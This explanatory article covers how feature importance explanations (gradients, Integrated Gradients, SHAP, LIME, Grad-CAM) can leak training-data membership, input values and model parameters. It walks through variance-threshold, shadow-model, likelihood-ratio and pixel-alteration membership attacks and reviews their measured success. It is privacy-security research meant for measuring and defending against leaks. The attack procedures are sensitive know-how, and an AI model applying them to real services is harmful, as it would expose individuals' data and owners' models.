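# How feature importance explanations can leak information about training data and model internals

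## What does a feature importance explanation contain, and what could it give away?

A feature importance explanation, also called an attribution, is a list of scores showing how much each input feature contributed to one prediction by a machine learning model. Developers use these scores to find faults in a model, and a bank or hospital can share them with the people its decisions affect. The scores depend on the model, the input record and often some reference data, so a reader may be able to infer details of any of these from the scores.

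Suppose a woman applies for a loan. The lender's model gives her 29 points, the lender turns down anyone below 35, and her rejection letter lists a score for each feature, including −5 for income and −4 for missed payments. Someone who steals the letter may try to compute her income from the −5. A rival lender could file a few hundred invented applications and use the replies to build a copy of the scoring model. An acquaintance who has her full credit file might try to find out whether her record was in the model's training data. If it was, the acquaintance would learn that she had borrowed from this lender before.

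The letter is imaginary, but Amazon sells software for producing one like it. Amazon publishes a sample notebook that trains a credit-risk model on German loan records and computes feature scores for the training and test sets. Amazon's *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify* describes a live service in which an application sends a record, the explainer queries the model, and one reply returns the prediction and the scores. A sample reply in Amazon's *程式碼範例* (code examples) contains a prediction of about 0.0006 and a list of signed scores that begins −0.0043, −0.0054.

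### How explainers compute the scores

A toy version of the lender's model makes the methods easier to compare:

$$f(x) = 20 + 0.5\,x_1 - 2\,x_2$$

Here $x_1$ is yearly income in thousands and $x_2$ is the number of missed payments. The applicant earns 30 thousand and has missed three payments, so she gets 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 points. The average past borrower earns 40 thousand, missed one payment, and gets 38 points.

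The simplest explanation is the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The input gradient measures, for each feature $i$, how much the output would move if that feature changed by a tiny amount. In the toy model it is (0.5, −2) for every applicant, because the input gradient of a linear model is its list of weights. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to image classifiers, drawing the size of the derivative at each pixel as a picture called a saliency map.

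A gradient can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although that input is the sole reason for the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the record $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a neutral input such as a black image:

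$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the record, then multiplies it by the feature's change from the baseline. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Each score depends heavily on the baseline. The applicant gets −5 for income and −4 for missed payments when the baseline is the average borrower, but +15 and −6 when it is all zeros. Google Cloud uses all zeros unless the customer supplies another baseline, and its *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that attributions only express a change relative to the baseline.

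The raw gradients of a deep network have another fault: they can jump about between images that look identical to the eye. SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages them over $n$ slightly noisy copies of the record:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues judged the pictures by eye. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked best, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies.

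LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), does without gradients. The explainer switches off random subsets of the features, asks the model for a prediction each time, and fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, to the answers:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

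In this formula, $z'$ records which features are on, and $z$ is the resulting input. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for inputs close to $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity in $g$. The scores are the coefficients of $g$, a linear approximation of the model near $x$.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the basis of SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations):

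$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\Big[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x) - f_S(x)\Big]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $f_S(x)$ is the average prediction for a person when only the features in $S$ are known. The score for feature $i$ is the change in the expected prediction when that feature is learned, averaged over every order in which the features could be learned. Before learning anything about the applicant, the lender expects 38 points, which is the base value. Learning that the applicant earns 30 lowers this to 33, and then learning of the three missed payments lowers it to 29, so the scores are −5 for income and −4 for missed payments. The reverse order gives the same scores here because the toy model is linear and the calculation treats the features as independent. The base value plus all the scores equals the prediction.

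The explainer computes an average prediction using background data, which are reference records that supply values for the features $S$ leaves out. These records often come from the training set. The number of subsets needed for an exact computation doubles with each added feature, so services use approximations. Kernel SHAP, the variant in Amazon's reply, fits a weighted regression much as LIME does. Google Cloud instead samples between 1 and 50 orderings of the features and suggests 25 for users who are unsure.

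Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, image models whose layers produce grids of numbers called feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, define it in two steps:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the score of the class in question, $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map of a late layer, $Z$ is the number of cells in the map, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result marks the image regions that raise the class score. It is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, so the "features" here are regions rather than pixels.

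| Method | What the explainer needs from the model | Reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Derivatives; one backward pass through the network | None |
| Integrated Gradients | Derivatives at 20 to 300 points | One baseline input |
| SmoothGrad | Derivatives at about 50 noisy copies | None |
| LIME | Predictions only, often thousands | A stand-in for features that are off; for tables, usually statistics of the training data |
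| SHAP | Predictions only for Kernel SHAP; faster variants use the model's structure | Background records or a baseline |
| Grad-CAM | Derivatives and feature maps inside a convolutional network | None |

The explainer normally runs on the operator's side, so the person who receives the explanation needs no access to the model's internals. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) divides the methods into backpropagation-based ones, such as the gradient and Integrated Gradients, and perturbation-based ones, such as LIME and SHAP. The division is not strict. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) classifies SmoothGrad as perturbation-based because it adds noise to the input, even though it averages gradients.

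A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have led to a different decision, such as the same application with an income of 42,000, which would have reached 35 points. An example-based explanation consists of whole records, which may come directly from the training set.

### Input gradients and training gradients

In privacy research, "gradient" can also refer to what parties share in federated or collaborative learning, where several parties, such as hospitals, train one model together without pooling their records. Each party computes a gradient on its own data and sends only that. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that a recipient could rebuild training images from such gradients almost pixel by pixel.

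That is a derivative of the training loss $\ell$ with respect to the model's parameters $W$, whereas an explanation contains a derivative of the output with respect to the input:

$$\frac{\partial\, \ell\big(f(x; W), y\big)}{\partial W} \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \frac{\partial f(x; W)}{\partial x}$$

The toy model shows the difference between the two gradients. If the lender trained it on squared error and the applicant were a training record with true outcome $y$, her parameter gradient would be $2(f(x)-y)$ times (1, 30, 3), where the 1 is for the constant term. Dividing by the first entry recovers her income and her missed payments. Her input gradient is (0.5, −2), which reveals the lender's secret coefficients but nothing about her. So Zhu and colleagues' result does not carry over to saliency maps, and any claim that those leak training data needs separate evidence.

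### Three things that can leak

For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's SHAP score as its weight times the difference between its value and its average, $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. The applicant's −5 is 0.5 × (30 − 40), so it combines a model parameter, her feature value and the average in the background data. *Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems* (Ezzeddine, 2024) describes the general risk that feature importance scores can expose gradients in a deep network or the feature values themselves.

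The first risk is to the training data. Training sets the model's weights, so every importance score depends indirectly on the records in the training set. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given record is a member of that set. The attacker already has the record and learns that the model's owner used it for training, which can itself be sensitive. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that chooses the dose of a medicine, where membership can reveal that a patient has the disease. The attacks in that paper used the model's predictions. Shokri, Strobel and Zick later ran the first membership inference tests on explanations.

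The explained record is the input whose prediction the scores explain. It need not be in the training data, and a new loan applicant's record normally is not. Feature inference recovers the record's values from the explanation report, the stored or transmitted copy of the explanation. Attribute inference tries to infer one sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, which may not be among the model's inputs. Names for these attacks vary across papers. *DeepLeak* (2026) lists feature inference, attribute inference and model inversion as separate lines of work, while other papers use "model inversion" for all of them.

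Attribute inference makes it hard to decide what should count as a leak. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues point out that a useful model reflects correlations that hold for a whole population, and that anyone who learns such a correlation can apply it to people outside the training data. If most applicants from one postcode belong to one ethnic group, an attacker who knows an applicant's postcode can often guess their ethnicity without seeing an explanation. An attack that uses explanations should be compared with that guess.

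The third asset is the model. Model extraction means recovering its parameters or training a surrogate, a copy that imitates its answers. This directly harms the owner's trade secret rather than anyone's privacy, but an attacker can then use the surrogate to prepare the other attacks. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the target model (the model under attack) give the same answer. Fidelity differs from accuracy because two models can be right equally often and still disagree about many individual applicants. The input gradient of a linear model directly reveals its weights, and parts of the same logic extend to some neural networks.

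### How an attacker gets hold of an explanation

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), compared 25 attack studies and found five ways the explanation reaches the attacker.

- The service returns it. The attacker sends a query and reads the scores in the reply, as any customer of an explaining service can.
- The attacker derives it from predictions. LIME and Kernel SHAP need nothing else, so whoever can query a model can run them at home, and an attacker can also train a surrogate and explain that. This path stays open after the operator switches explanations off.
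- The attacker takes it from another person's report: a stolen letter, a breached archive, a screenshot that the applicant posted herself. Limits on the number of queries do little here.
- Insiders have it. Developers and auditors may see quantities from training and debugging that no customer ever receives.
- The operator releases a global artefact, for example a small decision tree that approximates the whole model. Once it is public, nobody can meter its use.

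The paths differ in who is the caller, the data subject and the adversary. A rival lender who files invented applications is both the caller and the data subject. The thief with the letter may first send his own queries to learn how scores relate to incomes, then apply what he learns to a woman who never dealt with him. Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to identify the three roles separately in their studies.

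Oksuz and colleagues object to the label "black-box", the usual term for an attacker who cannot see a model's parameters. It covers a lender that answers yes or no, one that returns the points behind its decision, and one that returns an input gradient. With 20 features, a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit per query, while a gradient reveals 20 real numbers, which in a linear model are the hidden parameters. Calling the gradient service "white-box" would also be wrong, since the attacker has no direct access to the model. Oksuz and colleagues therefore separate what the attacker knows about the model from what the interface discloses. They describe each attack by its goal, the attacker's knowledge of the model, the prediction output, the path to the explanation, auxiliary data and the query budget. Query budgets need careful counting because one outside request can trigger thousands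 of model evaluations on the server. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' timings, a single LIME explanation used 5,000 perturbed samples.

### Measuring the leak

A successful attack on an explaining service does not prove that the explanation was at fault, because predictions leak as well. What matters for the decision to publish explanations is marginal leakage: what the attack gains from the explanation over the same attack with the prediction alone. Oksuz and colleagues write it as

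$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

where $M$ is a measure of success, $A$ the attack, $o$ the predictions, $e$ the explanations, $K$ the attacker's other knowledge and $Q$ the query budget. Everything except $e$ has to stay fixed. Many studies fall short of this, since they bring in a new optimiser or a new way of choosing queries together with the explanation.

How much an explanation adds depends heavily on what else the service returns. If the lender reports exact points, an outsider can raise one feature at a time by a small amount and estimate the gradient from the changes. This takes one more query than there are features, so getting the gradient from the lender saves queries but reveals little new. The same gradient reveals far more if the lender otherwise answers only yes or no. An explanation can also reveal the prediction itself. SHAP scores and their base value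 sum to the prediction, so anyone can calculate the points if a service withholds them but gives the base value and every score. An attack "from the explanation alone" may therefore rely partly on the prediction.

Studies of feature inference report the error in the recovered values or the share of values recovered closely enough, ideally compared with guesses from population averages. Studies of extraction report fidelity and the number of queries. Membership inference takes more setup because the attacker must first learn how a model's outputs differ between members and non-members. The standard tool is the shadow model, which Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's training data and trains several models of the same kind on it, noting which records went into each. The attacker then trains a classifier on these models' outputs, labelled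 as member or non-member, and applies it to the target model's output for the record in question. If the service returns explanations, the attacker can also include the feature importance scores in the classifier's input.

Studies have often reported a membership inference attack's average accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that this average hides the cases that matter. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, an attack that recognises 100 members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else is right about 100 + 9,950 people, or 50.25 per cent. An attack with a 50.25 per cent chance of being right about each person has the same average accuracy, but it recognises nobody with certainty.

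The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate can distinguish the two attacks. It is the share of members that an attack correctly identifies when it may wrongly flag almost no non-members. A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent here means ten people wrongly flagged. At that rate, the first attack identifies its 100 certain members, whose loss of privacy is complete, and about ten more by luck, for a true-positive rate of 1.1 per cent. The second identifies about ten members and wrongly flags ten non-members, which is no better than guessing.

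Another common summary is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random member gets a higher membership score than a random non-member. It has the same weakness because it averages over all false-positive rates, including those useless to an attacker. The first attack has an AUC of only about 0.505.

Real attacks can also have above-chance average accuracy without reliably identifying members. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple method that labels a record as a training member when the model's error on it is low. On an image classifier, its average accuracy was 60 per cent. Of the 1 per cent of images it rated most likely to be members, 48 per cent were members, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent it identified no members. Measuring performance at that rate takes large samples, because one false positive among 1,000 non-members already gives a rate of 0.1 per cent.

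## Can the scores alone show that a record was in the training data?

Suppose the acquaintance submits the applicant's credit file to the lender's service and looks only at the scores in the reply. Shokri, Strobel and Zick proposed a test for this case. The attacker measures how far the scores spread around their average and, if the spread is small, judges that the record was in the training data. The test doesn't require the model's parameters, the prediction or the true outcome of the loan.

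### The variance attack

The measure of spread is the variance of the explanation vector:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\phi(x)\big) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\phi_i(x) - \bar{\phi}(x)\big)^2, \qquad \bar{\phi}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i(x)$$

Here $n$ is the number of features. The attacker chooses a threshold $\tau$ and calls $x$ a member if $\mathrm{Var}(\phi(x)) \le \tau$.

Scores of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1 have an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3² + 0.3² + 0² = 0.18. Scores ten times smaller have a variance of 0.0018. With a threshold of 0.05, the attacker would classify only the record with the smaller scores as a member. The variance mostly reflects the overall size of the scores. Shokri and colleagues got the same results when they replaced the variance with the L1 norm, the sum of the scores' absolute values.

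They set the threshold in two ways. The optimal threshold gives the highest accuracy on records whose membership the experimenter already knows. A real attacker wouldn't have that knowledge, so this estimates the worst case. For a feasible attack, they trained one or three shadow models on similar data and applied the threshold that worked best on those to the target model. This assumes that the attacker knows the target's architecture and training settings. In *Towards a Game-theoretic Understanding of Explanation-based Membership Inference Attacks*, Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption and model an attacker who finds a threshold through repeated queries.

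### Why members might have smaller scores

The attack cannot work on the toy lending model. Its input gradient is (0.5, −2) for every applicant, so the variance is 3.125 for members and non-members alike. A logistic model behaves differently. Suppose the lender predicts the probability of repayment with weights $w$ and a constant $b$:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,w_i$$

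The weights are the same for everyone, but the factor $p(1-p)$ depends on the applicant. It is 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$ and 0.24 at $p = 0.6$, about 24 times larger. The variance of the scores is nearly 600 times larger because variance scales with the square of the scores. The logistic curve is steep around 0.5 and almost flat near 0 and 1, so small changes to the input barely move a confident prediction.

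Training reduces the model's loss, its error on the training records, by pushing its predictions for them towards the right answers. Shokri and colleagues argue that this moves members away from the decision boundary, where the model is undecided, and into the flat regions. The model hasn't been trained on new records, so they more often land where the slope is steep. This difference helps identify members only if the model overfits, that is, fits its training records better than new ones. If it is equally confident about both, their gradients are equally small.

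In the logistic model, the variance attack adds nothing to an attack on the prediction. The variance of the gradient is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla p(x)\big) = \big[p(1-p)\big]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$$

and $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ is the same for every record. Ranking records by this variance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the model's confidence. If the lender already reports $p$, the marginal leakage is zero. If it reports only "approved" or "refused", the explanation gives the attacker a measure of confidence that the lender had withheld.

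A confident prediction can also make a record that was not in the training data look like a member. For example, a model might give a new applicant a 99 per cent chance of repaying, and the applicant then defaults. The gradient for that record is tiny, so an attacker who relies on it would take the applicant for a member. An attacker who knows about the default can avoid this mistake by computing the loss on the record, which is large.

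In a deep network, the gradient also depends on where the record lies, because the network is more sensitive to its inputs in some regions than in others. So two records with the same confidence can have gradients of very different sizes. This variation could give the attacker extra information about membership, or it could be noise that hides the signal.

### What the first experiments found

Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on neural networks for six datasets. For each dataset they drew four samples, trained a target model on half of each, and attacked all four models. They repeated this 25 times, for 100 attacks per dataset. Half of the candidate records were in the target model's training data.

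| Dataset and task | Features | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Did gradient variance beat guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase: assign a shopper to one of 100 groups | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas: predict a hospital patient's main procedure out of 100 | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100: sort small photographs into 100 classes | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10: sort small photographs into 10 classes | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | No |
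| Hospital: predict a diabetic patient's readmission within 30 days | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| Adult: predict whether a person earns over $50,000 | 14, expanded to 104 | 85% | 85% | No |

On Purchase and Texas, where the attack worked, thresholds from three shadow models did almost as well as the optimal threshold. A realistic attacker with similar data would therefore do almost as well without knowing which records were in the training data. Integrated Gradients and two other backpropagation-based methods gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

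The failures on Adult and Hospital fit the logistic argument. Those models were about as accurate on new records as on training records, and even an attack that used the loss did no better than guessing. When Shokri and colleagues trained models for longer, which made the models overfit more, the explanation attack became more accurate.

Overfitting did not make the variance attack work on the image datasets. The attack failed on CIFAR-100, even though the model classified 97 per cent of its training images correctly and only 29 per cent of new ones. Shokri and colleagues found that gradient variance varies greatly from one image to the next. A single threshold therefore mostly separates images with large gradients from images with small ones, regardless of whether they were in the training data.

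The number of features also mattered. To isolate this effect, the researchers generated artificial datasets with between 1 and 10,000 features and trained a small network on 10,000 points from each. With up to about 100 features, the size of the gradient had almost no correlation with membership in the training data. A correlation appeared with thousands of features, then weakened as the number rose further.

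They suggest that when there are few features, 10,000 points fill the space densely, so members and non-members are equally likely to lie near the boundary. With more features, the points are sparse and the network can overfit. With too many, it fails to learn even the training data. The range in which the correlation appeared shifted with the size of the network, so there is no fixed number of features below which a model is safe. A large number of features doesn't guarantee that the attack will work either, since it did not succeed on the CIFAR images, which have 3,072.

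Shokri and colleagues also tested whether using only the variance loses useful information. They trained a neural network to recognise members from the whole explanation vector, using 20,000 explanations from the target model, most of them with known membership. This attacker knows far more than a realistic one would, but it did only slightly better than the variance threshold and still did poorly on CIFAR-10, Adult and Hospital.

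An attack network given the explanation, the prediction and the loss together did only as well as it did with the best of them alone. There was no evidence that the explanation added anything once the network had the loss. This is what the logistic model predicts. But computing the loss requires the record's true label, which someone who has only a decision and its explanation may not know.

### LIME and SmoothGrad

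Neither the variance threshold nor the learned attack beat guessing on SmoothGrad explanations, and the variance threshold also failed on LIME. The evidence on LIME is thin because each explanation took a few seconds to compute. Shokri and colleagues therefore tested only the Purchase and Texas datasets, using models trained on just 1,000 records and attacking 2,000 records at a time.

They reran the gradient attack at this smaller scale for comparison. It failed on Purchase, as the LIME attack had, so the LIME result there is weak evidence on whether LIME is safer than the gradient. The Texas result is more informative because the gradient attack succeeded there at that scale. It even did better than in the full-size experiment and beat the attack on predictions, which they could not explain.

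Shokri and colleagues conjecture that explanations of this type resist membership inference in general. LIME and SmoothGrad query the model on altered records that look unlike the training data, and training does not determine how the model behaves on them. If this is the reason, the explanations are also incomplete, because they do not show when a model is heavily overfitted. The experiments covered only attacks that infer membership directly from the scores. An attack that uses LIME scores to decide which parts of an image to alter does succeed.

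### Testing the attack at a low false-positive rate

Shokri and colleagues measured average accuracy. Liu, Wu and colleagues tested the same approach at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent in *Please Tell Me More* (2024). They trained an image classifier on each of four datasets and used a shadow model to train an attack network, which received the explanation and the loss. They compared this attack with an older one that used only the model's output.

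| Dataset | Members found without explanations | Members found with explanations, across seven methods |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 0.3–0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.1–0.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.5% | 0.2–0.3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.1% | 0.1–0.3% |

Random guessing that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of non-members would also find 0.1 per cent of members. The CIFAR-100 experiment had 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, and the older attack found 50 members while wrongly flagging ten non-members. With explanations added, it found between 30 and 60 members. The traffic-sign experiment had only 1,500 members, so the difference between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent is about three records.

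The attack with explanations also had the loss, which gave it an advantage, but it still found hardly any more members than the attack without them. The models were not unusually hard to attack. The CIFAR-100 classifier, for example, classified every training image correctly but only 45 per cent of new ones.

The results were different on the average measures. On CIFAR-100, the AUC rose from 0.718 to between 0.777 and 0.843, depending on the explanation method. The attack with explanations also used the loss, so the explanations may not account for the whole rise.

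Liu and colleagues also tested the explanations alone. They trained a large image classifier to sort Grad-CAM maps into members and non-members, and it was between 49.9 and 50.3 per cent accurate on all four datasets. *DeepLeak* reports a similar test on CIFAR-10 with seven explanation methods. A standard shadow-model attack on the scores alone found between 0.07 and 0.52 per cent of members at the same false-positive rate.

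Both studies used only images, on which the variance attack had already failed. Neither retested the Purchase or Texas datasets, so they do not show how many shoppers or patients an attacker could confidently identify as part of the training data from a gradient.

### Calibrating the test for each record

If gradients differ too much between images for one threshold to work, an attacker can give each image its own standard of comparison. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, do this with a likelihood-ratio test, which Carlini and colleagues had developed for attacks on predictions. For each candidate record, the attacker:

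1. trains several shadow models with the record in their training data and several without it;
2. explains the record with each shadow model and reduces each explanation to one number $s$, which can be its variance, its L1 norm or its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared scores);
3. fits one normal curve to the numbers from models that trained on the record and another to the numbers from models that did not;
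4. gets the target model's explanation, computes $s$, and compares how well the two curves account for it:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}\big(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}}\big)}{\mathcal{N}\big(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}}\big)}$$

A large $\Lambda$ suggests a member.

A plain photograph might have an L1 norm that averages 2 in models trained on it and 4 in models that were not, while a cluttered photograph averages 20 and 22. Assume all four distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model trained on both photographs and returns 2 and 20, the ratio is $e^2$, or about 7.4, for each, so the test gives equally strong evidence that each was in the training data. A single threshold high enough to catch the cluttered photograph would also flag the plain one even if the model had never trained on it. The ratio test also doesn't assume that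 members have smaller scores, because the shadow models are used to estimate whether training on a record raises or lowers its score.

Huang and colleagues applied the test to vision transformers, large image models already trained on a public image collection. They fine-tuned these models on five smaller datasets, so a "member" is an image from the fine-tuning set. For each dataset, they took 20,000 images and fine-tuned 33 copies of a model, each on a random half of them. Each copy was the target in turn, with the other 32 as shadow models.

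This gives the attacker a strong position, because the shadow models learn from the same pool of images as the target. On average, each shadow model shares half of its training images with the target.

The table shows the share of training records identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The explanation is the input gradient multiplied by the input, so an attacker who has the image can recover the gradient.

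| Dataset | Test accuracy | One threshold for all records | Likelihood ratio, variance | Likelihood ratio, L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 0.12% | 2.5% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 0.21% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 92% | 0.12% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Food 101 | 84% | 0.12% | 0.7% | 20.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the L1 attack finds about 930 of 10,000 members while wrongly flagging ten non-members, although its AUC is only 0.64. The Food 101 figure is less dependable because its standard deviation across the 33 runs was 14 percentage points.

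The single threshold performed close to guessing on the same models, so the improvement comes from the new test and not from choosing leakier models. This also helps reconcile the results with those of Liu and colleagues, who trained one attack network for all records.

The L1 attack also found 0.9 per cent of members on the traffic-sign dataset, nine times the rate of guessing, although that model classified 99.9 per cent of new images correctly. A small gap between training and test accuracy therefore does not guarantee protection against the calibrated attack. The choice of explanation greatly affected the attack's success. With a gradient-based approximation to SHAP, the L1 attack found between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of members across the five datasets. Private fine-tuning removed most of the leak in the settings Huang and colleagues tested.

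### Does the explanation add anything to the prediction here?

Huang and colleagues made one comparison with an attack based on the model's predictions, running the same likelihood-ratio test on the loss. The comparison covered one model on CIFAR-10 and one explanation method.

| Signal | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Members found at 1% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 5.4% | 9.5% | 0.570 |
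| Explanation, L1 norm | 9.3% | 15.6% | 0.639 |
| Explanation, L2 norm | 7.8% | 14.6% | 0.633 |
| Explanation, variance | 2.5% | 12.0% | 0.613 |

In this setting the L1 norm did better than the loss on every measure. In the logistic model, it could not do better than a well-designed attack on the prediction, because the confidence determines the gradient's size. The result suggests that a deep network's gradient can contain membership information that the loss lacks. However, it comes from one model on one dataset, and a test on the confidence might have done better than the test on the loss.

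It is also unclear whether an attacker would know enough to carry out the attack. Shokri and colleagues considered a separate threshold for each record but decided against it, because the attacker would have to train shadow models on the record and would need its true label to do so. Huang and colleagues say their attack needs no true labels, but their procedure trains shadow models on the record and its label. An attacker could instead use the target model's predicted label, which is nearly always right for training records if the model fits them almost perfectly. But the attacker could also use that label to estimate the loss, if the service reports the model's confidence.

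The comparison is between an attack that uses only the explanation and one that uses only the loss, so it does not measure how much the explanation leaks beyond what the loss already reveals. Huang and colleagues leave an attack that combines the two to future work. Their results show that scores can identify some members with confidence, but until someone runs the combined attack, it is unknown how many of those members the prediction would have exposed anyway.

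## Can an explanation expose membership by showing how firm a prediction is?

The attacks so far used the explanation scores directly. An attacker can also look for signs of membership by changing a record and seeing how much change it takes to alter the prediction, since predictions on training records often withstand more change than predictions on new ones. An explanation can help by showing which features to change, or how far the record is from the point where the prediction changes.

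An attacker can test how firm a prediction is without an explanation. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, identified members by altering the input and observing only the predicted label. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, attribute the test's success to members often lying farther from the model's decision boundary, which is also the tendency behind the variance attack.

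Suppose the lender answers only yes or no. The acquaintance can resubmit the applicant's file with a higher income each time until the answer changes. It changes at 42 thousand, which is 12 thousand above her real income. For an applicant one point short of approval, the answer would change after an increase of only 2 thousand.

Finding the nearest point on the boundary takes many queries when a record has hundreds of features, because there is no obvious direction in which to search. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) report in *XposedMIA* that Choquette-Choo and colleagues' distance attack needs about 2,500 queries per record to match their best attack on confidence scores. With fewer than 100 queries, the distance attack is only about four percentage points more accurate than the "gap attack", which classifies a record as a member whenever the model labels it correctly.

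### Altering the most important pixels

Liu and colleagues could not tell members from non-members by looking at Grad-CAM maps. They found it more useful to compare explanations of the same images from two models, one trained on those images and one not. On a similarity index where 1 means identical, the two sets of maps scored from 0.12 for Integrated Gradients to 0.73 for Grad-CAM.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model relies on the key parts of a training image, but only partly on those of a new one. If so, altering the important pixels should reduce the model's confidence faster for a training image than for a new one, and altering the unimportant pixels should reduce it more slowly.

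To carry out the attack, the attacker:

1. trains a shadow model on similar images, with known members and non-members;
2. gets an importance map for each image and ranks the pixels;
3. alters a growing share of the pixels, starting with the most important, and records how far the confidence falls at each step;
4. does the same starting with the least important pixels;
5. keeps the steps at which the shadow model's members and non-members differ most clearly;
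6. trains a small neural network on these falls in confidence, together with the loss and the image's class, and applies it to the target model.

The attacker fills each altered pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, because blacking out pixels would make the image unlike anything in the training data, and confidence could fall for that reason alone. When Liu and colleagues used the image's average colour instead, the share of members found on CIFAR-100 fell from 5.0 to 3.1 per cent, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

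The fall in confidence when important pixels are altered can help distinguish training images from others even when their losses are too similar to do so. For example, a model might classify two photographs with 99 per cent confidence when only one was in its training data. After an attacker alters the most important tenth of the pixels in each, confidence might drop to 60 per cent for the training photograph and 75 per cent for the other. These figures are invented, but Liu and colleagues found a clear average difference of this kind among CIFAR images whose loss was below 0.01.

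### How much of the gain comes from the explanation?

The attack needs many predictions for each image, while the older attacks that Liu and colleagues compared it with need only one, so it could do better even if the importance maps were useless. To check, they ran a version without explanations. They divided each image into segments of similar colour and texture, altered a growing share of the segments, and left the rest of the attack unchanged.

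The table shows the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The last column covers seven explanation methods: SmoothGrad, VarGrad (which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average), Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, its refinement Grad-CAM++, SHAP and LIME.

| Dataset | Older attack on the model's output | Repeated alterations, no explanation | Repeated alterations guided by an explanation |
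|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 4.3–5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0–1.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.8–2.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6–1.4% |

On CIFAR-100, repeated alterations raise the number of members found from 50 to 390 without explanations, and adding explanations raises it to between 430 and 520. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra queries and the better procedure. Explanations don't clearly improve the AUC, which is 0.935 without them and between 0.932 and 0.940 with them.

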